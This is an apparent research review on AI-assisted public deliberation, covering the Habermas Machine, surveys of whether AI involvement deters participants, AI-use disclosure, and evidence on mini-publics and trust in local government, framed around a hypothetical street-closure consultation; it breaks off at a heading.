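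Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. The designers had to choose a counting rule to pick the winner, and another defensible rule could have picked a different statement. Someone who thinks of the algorithm as a kind of calculator may overlook that choice and accept the statement as simply what the group thinks. If a participant endorses the winner because she believes nobody made such a choice, her trust is misplaced, even if the statement is good.

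This objection weakens the 56% result less, unless participants could tell which of the two statements the machine wrote. It matters more for the convergence, since people may move towards a text more readily if they think nobody with a point of view wrote it. However, participants converged similarly after human mediators' statements, which is some evidence against that explanation. A commentary in Communications of the ACM treats the machine's apparent neutrality as both a strength and a risk.

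The machine's developers come closest to answering the letter in their 2026 paper on the democratic trilemma, though they first presented the paper a month before the letter came out and don't cite the letter. Tessler and colleagues treat the machine's perceived impartiality as useful, because human facilitators could start from its drafts. They also admit that an LLM's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of what it produces, and they recommend explaining to participants how the system works. An explanation would meet Cohen and Kugelberg's concern only if it covered the choices as well as the mechanics.

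The machine also gives each member's ranking equal weight. Spang and Coeckelbergh challenge this choice in another response, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. On Mill Street, the shopkeeper might lose her living because of the closure while a cyclist saves two minutes, so counting their rankings equally is not obviously fair. But if the software gave her ranking more weight, somebody would have to decide how much more, which would give the organisers a new way to steer the result.

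### Whether minority views survive the summary

A group statement can win wide approval and still leave out what a few people said. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a language model that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers. For each question, they found the direction in this space that runs from agreement to disagreement, and gave each opinion and each group statement a position along it. They then estimated the minority's weight, *w*, from:

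statement's position = *w* × minority's position + (1 − *w*) × majority's position

If the majority's opinions average 0 and the minority's average 10, a statement at 2.9 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The machine's first statements gave the minority this weight, which matched the minority's average size of 29%. After members wrote critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than a weight proportional to the minority's size.

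This is good evidence that the critiques made a difference, but it measures which way a text leans, not what it contains. A statement that "many residents have serious concerns about the closure" would lean towards the shopkeeper's side without mentioning her deliveries. The measure is also rough, since the positions of people's written opinions accounted for only 41% of the variation in the positions they reported in the survey. And although the texts moved towards the minority, members more often moved towards the majority, which gained supporters in 29–32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, compared with 20–26% for the minority.

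These findings come from groups of about five, where each member can easily see whether the statement mentions her point. Tessler and colleagues expect new problems in larger groups. A machine optimized for maximum endorsement from thousands of people might write something short and bland. It is already hard to tell whether the AI invented an opinion when a statement draws on 1,000 of them. The model that predicts people's rankings may also be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English or another language.

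Results from larger collections of opinions are less encouraging than those from small groups. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues gathered opinions from 3,000 people on ten public questions and had 4,500 people judge summaries of them. They used these judgements to train a model to score many more summaries, then tested 18 LLMs, which tended to underrepresent minority positions. Newer models may do better, but a council would need to test them on its own residents' comments to know.

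Participants' ratings are unlikely to reveal that a summary has left out a minority's main concern. Suppose 1,000 residents rate a summary's fairness from 0 to 10. If it omits the main concern of 50 of them, who each give it a 2, and the other 950 each give it a 9, the average is 8.65.

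## Whether knowing that AI is involved puts people off

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far had agreed to take part, usually for pay, before they encountered the software. A council can't count on residents agreeing to take part. If it writes to the shopkeeper on Mill Street that an AI tool will summarise her comments, she may throw the letter away, and then nobody will mention her loading bay.

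In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked Germans how they would feel about joining a deliberation in which either AI or people did some of the organising.

### The German experiment

The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then surveyed 1,850 members of an online panel in February 2025. Quotas for age, gender, region and education made the sample resemble the adult population.

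The researchers wrote short descriptions of twelve jobs involved in running an online deliberation. Some concerned who takes part and what they discuss, such as selecting a balanced group. Several involved processing what people say, by summarising contributions, mapping arguments or adding up preferences. The rest included checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour and translating. Each respondent read six descriptions picked at random. In three of the six, also picked at random, AI did the job, and in the other three humans did it. The AI and human versions of each description were otherwise worded almost identically.

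After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in taking part. They also rated five statements about the quality of the process, including "I trust this process".

When humans did the job, 47.4% of ratings showed some interest in taking part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. AI therefore put off about one in six of the people who would otherwise have been interested. The share expecting good quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. These drops are small, at about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality, but the sample was large enough to rule out chance.

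Respondents rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones, but they were especially reluctant about AI that processes information and arguments, which is where many researchers think it has most to offer. Supporters of wider listening would expect people not to mind AI much as long as it only assists. This reluctance is awkward for them because summarising, the kind of assistance they most often propose, involves processing information and arguments.

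The researchers also asked people who had shown little or no interest to explain why. Of these 761 people, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

### Who would stay away

The drop in interest was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI for society, and larger among those who saw more risks. Based on the published estimates, interest would fall by about 0.47 points on the seven-point scale when AI did the job among people who rated the risks one standard deviation above average, and by about 0.13 points among those one standard deviation below. The drop was also smaller among people who thought an AI could have a personality or a sense of humour. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

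Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that AI could create a new "deliberative divide", in which people who are wary of AI drop out of public discussions. They say this divide cuts across those of education and social background, but the evidence for that is thin. In the survey, education and income did not predict interest in taking part, but the researchers also say they don't know how attitudes to AI are distributed across society. If people with less education are warier of AI, the new divide would deepen the existing divide in education.

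The divide could noticeably change who takes part. Suppose that the warier half of a town would be as interested as the other half in a discussion run by people, and that the whole drop of 7.4 points comes from the warier half. The warier half would then make up about 41% of the interested residents instead of 50%. Organisers could correct the proportions by asking people about AI during recruitment and setting a quota, as they do for age. But the wary people who agreed to come might still be the least wary in their group.

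The worst case for a process meant to restore trust is that the people who distrust AI also distrust the government. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not measure trust in institutions, but other research suggests some overlap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, describes research in Thailand in which trust in the government's AI depended largely on trust in the government. If the same is true on Mill Street, an AI-supported discussion would mostly attract residents who already trust the council. The council could learn little from their satisfaction about the residents it had hoped to win back.

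### From a description to an invitation

None of the respondents joined a discussion or used an AI tool. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider this a strength, because people who receive a real invitation also have to decide from a description. That is a good argument, but their descriptions differed from a real invitation in ways that could exaggerate the drop. Each respondent saw some jobs done by AI and others done by humans, which drew attention to the contrast. A real letter describes one process, and also gives the topic, the date and the payment. None of the descriptions had AI and humans sharing a job, as they do in many real systems, including the Stanford platform.

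People can also express interest without committing to take part. Only a few per cent of the people whom Taiwan's government texted about scam advertisements volunteered, far below the 40% or more who expressed interest in Germany. Those who volunteer might care much less or much more about AI than the average respondent. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest observing whether people accept a real invitation, which would answer the question better than another survey.

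The closest evidence from other countries is about election campaigns, which people may expect to be more manipulative than a council. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them about an issue they cared about. The imagined contact came from either a human or an AI chatbot and aimed either to inform or to persuade.

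AI made no difference to people's willingness to talk in either country, perhaps because few wanted to talk to an opposing campaign anyway. But it lowered their opinion of the organisation behind the campaign by about 0.4 SD in both countries, compared with about 0.3 SD for openly trying to persuade people. The drop from AI was largest when the contact was only meant to inform, so a council can't assume that a neutral purpose will protect its reputation if it uses a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that an organisation that tracks only how many people take part could miss this harm.

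However, British respondents who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to the chatbot. Based on the published estimates, those one standard deviation above average in avoidance would be slightly more willing to talk to AI than to a person. The American result was similar but could easily be due to chance. AI might therefore bring in some people who dislike political arguments, even as it keeps out others who distrust the software.

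### People who have already joined

An experiment with a real discussion found that the AI label had almost no effect. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) paid people in the UK to discuss whether healthcare should use AI. Participants talked by text for ten minutes in groups of four or five, and in most groups a bot called Alex joined in. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with a list of arguments that the researchers had compiled from a survey of 66 experts. The bot then posted an argument from the list that nobody had mentioned, beginning "Have you considered".

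The second of their two studies, with 2,611 people, tested the effect of disclosing that the bot was an AI. Some groups saw the bot as "Alex (Moderator)" and others as "Alex (AI Moderator)". In other groups it appeared as an ordinary participant, with or without the AI label, and comparison groups had no bot. Groups without a bot raised 15.4 different arguments on average, compared with 17.4 for groups with the unlabelled moderator and 16.6 for those with the labelled one. The difference between the two moderators could be due to chance.

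People felt that the discussion represented different views less well when there was a moderator bot. The drop was about 0.19 SD whether or not they were told the bot was AI, so the label doesn't seem to explain it. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments may have felt like intrusions because they did not always fit the conversation.

Each condition had about 520 people, so the label looks unlikely to have had a negative effect as large as the 0.22 SD drop in expected quality in Germany. The table gives the results in SDs. Negative numbers mean that people reacted worse to AI than to a human or, in the last row, to an unlabelled bot.

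| Experiment | What people judged | Willingness to take part | Opinion of the process or organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2025 | Descriptions of deliberation | −0.15 | −0.22 (expected quality) |
| United States, 2026 | Description of campaign contact | 0.01 | −0.40 (organisation) |
| United Kingdom, 2026 | Description of campaign contact | −0.02 | −0.39 (organisation) |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | A discussion they had joined, with a moderator bot | Not measured | −0.01 (representation of views) |

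Vuk and colleagues contrast their result with the German one, but the two could both be right. Their experiment started once people had joined, so it missed anyone who would have refused to join a discussion with AI. The label may also have told people little they had not guessed, since a participant who always writes "Have you considered" is easy to recognise as a program.

Other users have also been fairly content. Tessler and colleagues report that participants rated the Stanford platform's automated discussions as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, and many people in the charity experiments preferred having an LLM facilitator. But people can still judge AI more harshly after experiencing its output. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research in which people rated identical texts far more positively when they were labeled "Human" than when they were labeled "AI".

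### Labels on real proposals

A field experiment in Italy should show how disclosure affects people who take part without being paid by researchers. In *Prompting Democracy*, Galasso and colleagues (2026) registered a trial on *Le Primarie delle Idee* ("the primaries of ideas"), a platform where users write policy proposals and support, discuss and vote on each other's. Some users develop their proposals in conversation with an AI assistant, and others fill in a template themselves.

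Between 25 June and 20 September 2026, the researchers randomly assigned users to see or not see a tag on each proposal saying whether its author had used AI. They will compare how often the two groups supported proposals, commented on them, shared them and joined related events. They also randomly assigned users to write with or without AI, but did not force them to comply. This should help separate the effect of using AI to write a proposal from the effect of the tag on readers. If AI makes proposals clearer but the tag makes readers ignore them, a trial that varied only one of the two could miss the other's effect.

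The trial has no results yet. It runs until the end of January 2027, and as of 13 October 2026 the researchers had not received the data. They planned for at least 393 users in each group, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD. The trial could therefore miss a drop as small as the 0.15 SD fall in willingness in Germany, unless many more people use the platform. Like the experiment with Alex, it starts with people who have already signed up. The planned outcomes for the tag measure what people do on the platform, so even a clear result would not show whether disclosure changes their trust in public institutions.

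### Whether to tell people, and how

A council could avoid putting people off by hiding the AI's role. But if residents trusted the discussion because they wrongly believed an official had read every comment, their trust would be unwarranted, even if the AI's summary were excellent.

Hiding the AI's role is also risky. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, but that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. Disclosure lowered trust however it was worded and whether or not it was voluntary. The research included 13 experiments and more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Suppose disclosure would lower trust in a council by 5 points and exposure would lower it by 15. Even if it cared only about trust, the council would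 benefit from hiding the AI only if the chance of being found out were below one in three. The chance seems likely to be higher than that, because staff, suppliers and journalists could all reveal it.

Secrecy could also make residents suspicious of work that people did themselves. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research in which readers distrusted AI-written text when they believed that some texts came from AI and others did not. Once residents know that the council sometimes uses AI without saying so, they may doubt even a summary that an official wrote without it.

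The better question is therefore how to disclose the use of AI. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no notice about AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Trust was about as high with the one-line notice as with no notice, but lower with the detailed notice, even though it said that a human had reviewed the article. The detailed notice also listed more of the work that AI had done, so the result doesn't show that human review fails to reassure people. The sample was also small, and everyone read the articles without notices first.

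About two thirds of these readers still said they preferred the detailed notice, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option of seeing the details. Both notices made people check the articles' sources more often, especially the detailed one. This is arguably an advantage for a council, though it might worry a news outlet, because warranted trust depends on people being able and willing to check.

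The content of the details probably matters too. In a Belgian experiment covered by *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust. The review also cites research suggesting that more human involvement and a way to appeal could improve people's views. One participant in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues wanted to know how the AI had been programmed and what its biases were, and a promise of "responsible AI" would not include that information. The council could put one line on the invitation, linked to a page showing which official checks the summary, how she checks it and how residents can correct it. This seems the most promising format, but it still needs testing on real invitations.

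Letting people avoid the AI might help more than any wording. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes an assembly in a German town whose members could, whenever they liked, ask a chatbot about what the experts had told them. On Mill Street, the council could let the shopkeeper give her comments to an official who would add them to the summary by hand. If the council later ran that summary through an LLM, it would have to tell her that too.

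## Whether trust reaches institutions and people who did not take part

A shopkeeper who joins a council's discussion may find it fair without trusting the council more. Most of the town will not have taken part, so any wider change in trust has to reach people who at most read about the discussion in the local paper. Most studies measure neither effect, because they ask participants what they thought of the process on the day.

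### Participants who trusted the council already

In *Building faith in democracy*, Boulianne (2018) studied a six-day deliberation whose participants sent recommendations to a city council, which then responded. The study surveyed participants four times over two and a half years and compared them with the general public using three opinion polls. Participants had more political trust than the public both before and after the event, probably because people willing to spend six days advising a council already expect councils to listen. If the study had surveyed them only afterwards, this existing difference would have looked like an effect of the event.

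Lisbon's city government chooses the members of its citizens' assembly at random, which allows a fairer comparison because chance plays a large part in deciding who attends. According to *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies*, two full days of discussion increased participants' knowledge of the issue and their external efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like them. Trust also rose, but that finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. Participants did not become better at recognising how hard collective decisions are, so greater sympathy for the council doesn't seem to explain the rise in trust. This is good evidence that taking part can change people's view of the government that invited them, but it concerns assemblies in general, not software.

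In *Rebuilding Trust*, Kim, Dale and Tsoir study whether taking part in a company-sponsored deliberation changes people's trust in one another and in the sponsor. The company, Meta, held an online forum in which 1,500 people deliberated about AI chatbots. The researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among participants with the change among similar people who did not take part. If participants' trust in Meta rose from 40% to 46% while other people's rose from 35% to 38% (invented figures), the estimated effect would be 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points.

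This method accounts for participants who start out more trusting, as those in Boulianne's study did, but it is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum. The conference abstract by Kim and colleagues gives no results, so for now the study is more useful as a model for testing a council's forum than as evidence that forums work. Even if the forum clearly raised trust in Meta, a council's forum might not raise trust in the council, because people can stop using a company's products more easily than they can leave a town.

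### Feeling heard without having spoken

In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about their local government before and after they used VoicesView, an AI tool that covers recordings of 110 council meetings in Seattle and Ann Arbor, Michigan. A resident picks a topic such as housing, or types in their own, and the tool finds ten relevant comments that members of the public made at the meetings. An LLM summarises them and links each claim to a video of the person speaking.

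Seventy-two residents tried it for a median of about seven active minutes. The share who agreed that their voice is heard in local government decisions rose from 28% (20 people) to 46% (33 people). The share who thought public commenters were good advocates for issues they cared about rose from 49% to 62%.

The study had no control group, so we can tell that answers changed between the two surveys but not why. The surveys were only days apart, so events in the two cities had little time to change people's minds. But participants had just answered questions about their council and expected $20 for exploring its meetings, and this may have changed their answers regardless of what the tool showed them.

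For example, the share of participants who knew their city's rules for public comment rose from 53% to 74%, which Yan and colleagues treat as a striking benefit of VoicesView. But participants saw the correct rule in the first survey as soon as they answered that question. Some of the improvement, and perhaps all of it, may come from remembering that answer. A control group that took both surveys without using the tool would have shown how much.

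The rise in feeling heard doesn't have that flaw, and the answers to other questions make it somewhat more credible. Participants did not become more convinced that commenters influence the council (13 moved up and 13 moved down), and their views of whether local government is responsive hardly changed. People who only wanted to please the researchers would probably have given more positive answers to every question.

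If the tool did cause the rise, it made people feel heard even though they had told the council nothing. Yan and colleagues suggest that seeing others voice a shared concern may have a similar effect to voicing it oneself. That feeling can be accurate. If the shopkeeper finds that two other traders have already complained about deliveries, she knows the council has heard the point, though not whether it will act. The participants did not conclude that it would, and fourteen of them asked for future tools to show what councils decided and whether they followed through.

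The tool may do less for people whose priorities differ from those they attribute to their neighbours. The 17 participants with the largest differences gained 0.18 points on the five-point "voice is heard" question, compared with 0.38 for everyone else. With such a small group, that gap could easily be due to chance. The sample was 61% Democrats and 4% Republicans, and 72% had a degree, so it provides little evidence about residents with other politics or less education.

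### A year later

According to the systematic review *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, most evidence of change among participants comes from surveys just before and just after the event, and it is unclear how long the changes last. This matters because a council would gain little from a rise in trust that faded within a month.

In 2021, 962 Americans deliberated about climate and energy in 104 small groups on the Stanford platform, which automates most of a moderator's work. A comparison group of 661 only answered the questionnaires. In one of the longer follow-ups, researchers questioned both groups again about a year later, shortly before the 2022 congressional elections. Among people who had deliberated, those who considered climate important to their vote were much more likely to want the Democrats, the party more in favour of climate action, to control Congress. This link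 was weak in the comparison group. Among people who gave climate the highest importance, support for Democratic control was about 10 points higher for those who had deliberated.

The researchers ran the same analysis for crime and democracy, which were not on the agenda, and found no such difference. This makes it more likely that the discussion itself had a lasting effect. The 10-point figure is less certain, because the researchers sorted people by how important they considered climate when asked a year after the event. Deliberation may have changed how people were sorted, so the two sets of people being compared may differ in other ways.

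The result shows that a discussion with an automated moderator can still affect how people connect issues to votes a year later. The analysis did not cover trust in public institutions, and any effect on that trust could fade faster or slower. What people see Congress do after the discussion affects their trust in it, but not whether they remember an argument about nuclear power.

Boulianne, Chen and Kahane (2020), in *Mobilizing mini-publics*, found that two and a half years after taking part in a deliberation, people talked about politics and volunteered more than the general population. They may have been more active to begin with, but their knowledge and engagement also increased over three surveys, which is harder to explain by self-selection. The increase depended partly on how far participants felt that real deliberation had taken place. If the same is true of AI-supported events,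 a consultation in which people only click "agree" or "disagree" may have a smaller lasting effect on them.

### People who only read about it

A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who deliberate on a public question. Even a large one leaves out nearly everyone. *Scaling Up* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) tested how people who did not take part react, using an experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, where mini-publics helped lead to legal abortion and same-sex marriage.

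Participants first said whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. They then read an invented story in which the decision always went against their view. A third of the stories involved no mini-public. In another third, a mini-public recommended what was later decided, and in the rest, it recommended the opposite. Either parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

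When the decision followed the mini-public's advice, people rated the process 0.96 points fairer on a scale from 0 to 10 than when there had been no mini-public, and they were 0.58 points more willing to accept the decision. When the decision went against the advice, the gain in fairness fell to 0.45 points and acceptance did not clearly change.

The gains came from people with low trust in politicians. Those who rated their trust at 6 or more out of 10 reacted in much the same way with or without a mini-public. This result is less certain than the main one because the subgroups were smaller, but it is encouraging for governments that want to win back distrustful citizens. Using AI could undo these gains if the same citizens also distrust AI.

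Holding a referendum raised perceived fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2, more than a mini-public did even when the government took its advice. Germann and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People may care most about who makes the final decision, in which case an AI-supported consultation of 100,000 people would still be only advice. Or they may think it fairer to give everyone a say than to give it to a few people chosen by lot, in which case software that lets a whole town take part could seem fairer than a mini-public of 50 people.

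Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that people outside a mini-public are more supportive of it and its outcomes when they see its members as "people like them". An AI summary of 10,000 comments represents far more people than a mini-public, but residents may find those people harder to picture. Recordings of individual speakers, like those in VoicesView, might help.

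### When the government ignores the advice

The Irish experiment measured reactions to a decision. *Can the use of minipublics backfire* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) also measured trust in the government, using a subject close to the Mill Street case. The researchers showed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, invented newspaper articles about how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, a mini-public of 50 citizens chosen by lot recommended two measures, such as bicycle lanes or better railways, and the Flemish government then adopted both, one or neither. In other versions, the government decided without a mini-public.

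The table shows how far reactions differed from those to a decision made without a mini-public.

| | Advice followed | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland: fairness of the process (0–10) | +0.96 | +0.45 |
| Ireland: acceptance of the decision (0–10) | +0.58 | No clear change |
| Flanders: fairness of the process (1–7) | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Flanders: acceptance of the decision (1–7) | +0.45 | −0.53 |
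| Flanders: trust in the government on transport (1–7) | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Flanders: general trust in the government (1–7) | No clear change | −0.24 |

In the experiment, people trusted the Flemish government slightly more on transport if it followed the advice, but their general trust in it did not clearly rise. Rejecting the advice lowered both kinds of trust. If this holds outside the experiment, a council that asks for advice and then ignores it will lose trust, but one that follows the advice can't expect much gain beyond the issue in question, because one good decision about bicycle lanes is weak evidence of how a government will handle schools or taxes.

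The experiments disagree about whether rejecting a mini-public's advice does harm or just has no benefit. The design of the Irish experiment may explain this. The final decision always went against the reader's view, so any rejected advice was advice the reader agreed with. Knowing that a group of ordinary citizens had agreed with them may have made readers less disappointed. In Flanders, the mini-public's recommendations were chosen at random, so readers often didn't have this consolation.

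The same feature makes the positive result from Ireland harder to interpret. When the decision followed the advice, both the mini-public and the final decision-makers had disagreed with the reader. Readers may have accepted the result because two separate bodies reached the same conclusion, rather than because the government had listened to citizens. Germann and colleagues found that people changed their minds about basic income equally often in all versions of the story, so the mini-public doesn't seem to have persuaded them that the decision was right. But someone can still think a decision is wrong and find it more reasonable because others reached it independently.

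Most real governments adopt some of the advice but not all of it. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 mini-publics in which about four in ten had all their recommendations implemented, five in ten had some and one in ten had none. In 39 Spanish cases of citizen participation, about one in ten had all implemented, eight in ten had some and one in ten had none. When the Flemish government in the articles adopted only one of the two measures, support was 0.15 to 0.32 points lower, depending on the question, than when it decided alone.

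These figures allow a rough calculation of what an average mini-public does for trust on its own issue. With the OECD's proportions, and taking the whole range for partial adoption, the effect in the general public would be:

(0.4 × 0.20) − (0.5 × 0.15 to 0.32) − (0.1 × 0.26) = −0.02 to −0.11

With the Spanish proportions, it would be −0.13 to −0.26. On this estimate, mini-publics as governments now use them would leave outsiders' trust unchanged or reduce it slightly. The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that everyone hears what happened to the advice and adopting one measure out of two looks worse than adopting 18 out of 20. The analysis of partial adoption was also exploratory. Still, the result depends mainly on what governments do with the advice, which an AI tool does not control. A tool that produces 40 recommendations instead of the 10 a mini-public would have produced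 could make full adoption less likely.

According to a count that Germann and colleagues cite, the French government rejected 53% of the recommendations of the Citizens' Convention for Climate and weakened or modified another 37%. Neither experiment shows what happens to trust when a government does this repeatedly. Germann and colleagues warn that people might then turn against the process.

A council that can't follow the advice it gets can still explain why. *Does the Meeting Style Matter* describes an experiment in which people watched one of three clips of real school board meetings. According to its summary, people who saw meetings with more public participation and deliberation, including reasoned replies, trusted local officials more. This gives some support to Gordon's view that people judge governments by how they respond, but the clips combined participation with replies, so the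 replies may not account for all of the difference. Jelle Turkenburg reached a similar conclusion in a doctoral thesis on combining citizen participation with ordinary decision-making, according to the University of Twente's *Citizen participation does not resolve political mistrust* (2026). Turkenburg argues that participation has to be a credible part of how governments decide, not a project "bolted onto business as usual".

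### Voters who take advice they do not trust

The experiments in Ireland and Flanders used invented decisions, and many people paid little attention to them. In Ireland, 40% could not correctly recall how the story ended, although the results were similar among those who remembered everything. Voters in several American states have had to judge a real process, the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel of citizens studies a ballot proposal and writes a statement to help other voters.

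Már and Gastil, in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics*, ran survey experiments about deliberative panels in three states. On average, voters were unsure whether to trust the panels or leaned towards distrust. People of colour, poorer people and younger people trusted them more than white, richer and older people did. Telling voters how the panels worked did not make the panels seem more legitimate. One result suggests that trust fell when people learned that the panels had heard balanced testimony from both sides, perhaps because this reminded them of party politics.

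That is awkward for organisers of AI-supported deliberation, who often hope that explaining the safeguards will reassure people. The explanation did not reassure these voters, though honesty may still be a reason to give one.

The panels' statements nevertheless improved voters' knowledge and changed some votes, beyond the effect of the official voter pamphlet. This influence depended little on whether voters trusted the panel. Readers can check an argument about a tax proposal against what they already know, without trusting the people who wrote it. A good AI summary might therefore help a town decide about Mill Street even if few residents trust the software or the council.

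Evidence from Oregon is more encouraging about trust in government. Democratic Audit's *Improving access to information and restoring the public's faith in democracy* (2019) describes a study of the state's 2010 election. During the campaign, voters who knew about the Citizens' Initiative Review became slightly more confident that the government cares about the public and works in its interest, while voters who had not heard of it became less confident. Readers of the panel's statement also felt better able to understand policy and make good decisions. A 2012 survey confirmed the results.

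Following both groups through the same campaign is better than comparing them once, because both saw the same advertisements and scandals. But nobody assigned voters to learn about the Review. People who follow the news closely were more likely to hear of it, and they may respond to a campaign differently even without it. Democratic Audit describes the changes as small. Small changes may still matter, because a state can inform millions of voters about a panel much more cheaply than it can invite them to join one.

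### What governments have recorded

Governments have used AI-supported deliberation for years, so their records might show whether it raises trust. The largest recent collection is the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which reviews 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. It finds that AI is mostly used in pilots and one-off participation projects, with local governments leading its adoption. The most common uses are analysing what participants wrote, helping them through chatbots, and translating.

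The OECD based its review on desk research and designed it to classify the tools and their risks, not to test their effects. The review's argument that participation builds trust relies on a correlation in OECD survey data, in which people who feel they have a say are more likely to trust the government. The review also lists public resistance to AI as a risk to trust and recommends that governments keep low-tech alternatives for people with limited digital access.

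*Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that partnered with the OECD on the review, gives examples. In Cambridge in the UK, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse comments from a public consultation in 2024. In Finland, the innovation agency Sitra used Polis in a consultation that attracted more than 18,000 people. The foundation says that AI strengthens participation only if it improves governments' ability to listen, but these figures measure only time saved and the number of participants. Officials could use the time saved to act on the comments, or the saving could mean that fewer officials read them.

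Washington, DC, worked with the researchers behind deliberation.io and opened the platform to the public in July 2025, asking how much the city government should support AI innovation. People took part anonymously, and the city did not check where they lived, partly because it also wanted to hear from commuters. StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.'s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* reports that the technology office was still gathering responses four months later and had set no end date for the test.

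The platform also supported a public listening session that July. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), the technology office concluded mainly that people want AI to make dealing with the government easier. A technology office would find that conclusion easy to accept, though it may well be what people said. The office told StateScoop that the platform had helped officials understand residents' views. Neither article mentions a policy that changed as a result or a survey of whether residents trusted the city more.

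California's state government runs Engaged California, which began with the question of how to rebuild after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. Weinberg describes this as a subject so complex that only AI can sort the comments at scale. Weinberg reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Both would be good places to study trust, because residents had homes or land at stake and some were bound to be disappointed. But Weinberg uses these examples to show how much material the software could handle.

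The table sets these cases beside Taiwan's consultation on Uber. "Not reported" means that the accounts discussed here give no answer.

| Government use | People taking part | What the government did with the result | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | 1,238 on the opinion map | Created legal rules for app-based taxis | Not reported |
| Engaged California, fire recovery | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
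| Washington, DC, on AI, 2025 | Not reported | Used it to inform its AI policy; no specific change reported | Not reported |
| Fort Collins, land use | More than 4,000 responses | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cambridge, UK, 2024 | Not reported | Analysed comments in about half the time | Not reported |
| Finland, 2024 | More than 18,000 | Not reported | Not reported |

Taiwan has the clearest record of follow-through, but the national trust figures Tang quotes can't isolate the effect of one consultation. The other governments may hold unpublished data. The most valuable would be answers from residents who heard about a consultation but did not join it, since they are the majority in each of these places.

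Washington's technology office has said it may use the platform for local budgets next. That would be a harder test than a general question about AI, because money spent on repairing one street is not available for another, and residents whose street isn't repaired will want to know what happened to their comments.

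## Whether people feel more connected to one another

A discussion about Mill Street might change what the shopkeeper and the cyclists think of each other, even if it doesn't increase trust in the council. Contact theory gives a reason to expect this. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice when the groups meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of an institution. Later reviews found that contact can help without all four conditions but works best when they occur together, according to *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021).

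They argue that a Deliberative Poll meets all four. Moderators treat everyone's opinion as worth hearing, each small group works together on questions for the experts, and the organisers and the press take the event seriously. After a Deliberative Poll in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason.

Participants also hear each other's reasons and learn something about each other's lives. Larry Diamond, one of the researchers behind a large American event, told Stanford News (2021) that conservative professionals there talked with homeless people, and that participants "began to see one another as human beings". Participants get replies to their own points too, so if a cyclist answers what the shopkeeper said about her loading bay, she knows that at least one opponent was listening.

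### What each tool keeps

Software can preserve these sources of connection or remove them.

| | Contact with other participants | Reasons and life stories | Being answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | None | Statements of up to 140 characters | Votes but no replies |
| Habermas Machine | None | Whatever survives in the group statement | The text may change, but no member replies |
| AI interviewer | None | Only if organisers share excerpts | Only by the program |
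| Text chat with LLM rewordings | One other person | Yes | Yes, sometimes in the LLM's words |
| Video room run by software | About ten people | Yes, in short turns | Yes |
| Weekend in one place | Yes, including meals | Yes | Yes |

Contact theory gives no reason to expect much from a tool that collects written opinions and returns one text, because the participants never meet. Such a tool might still improve people's opinion of their opponents by showing them reasonable arguments. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, hearing recordings of opponents' voices increased respect for them but not the wish to interact with them.

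In theory, a video room does much better. Timed turns help give participants equal status, although 45 seconds leaves them little time to talk about their lives. Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the Stanford platform, write that people find camaraderie over coffee and shared meals in ways the team has not been able to reproduce online, and that this may justify the cost of meeting in person for some events.

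### A weekend in Dallas

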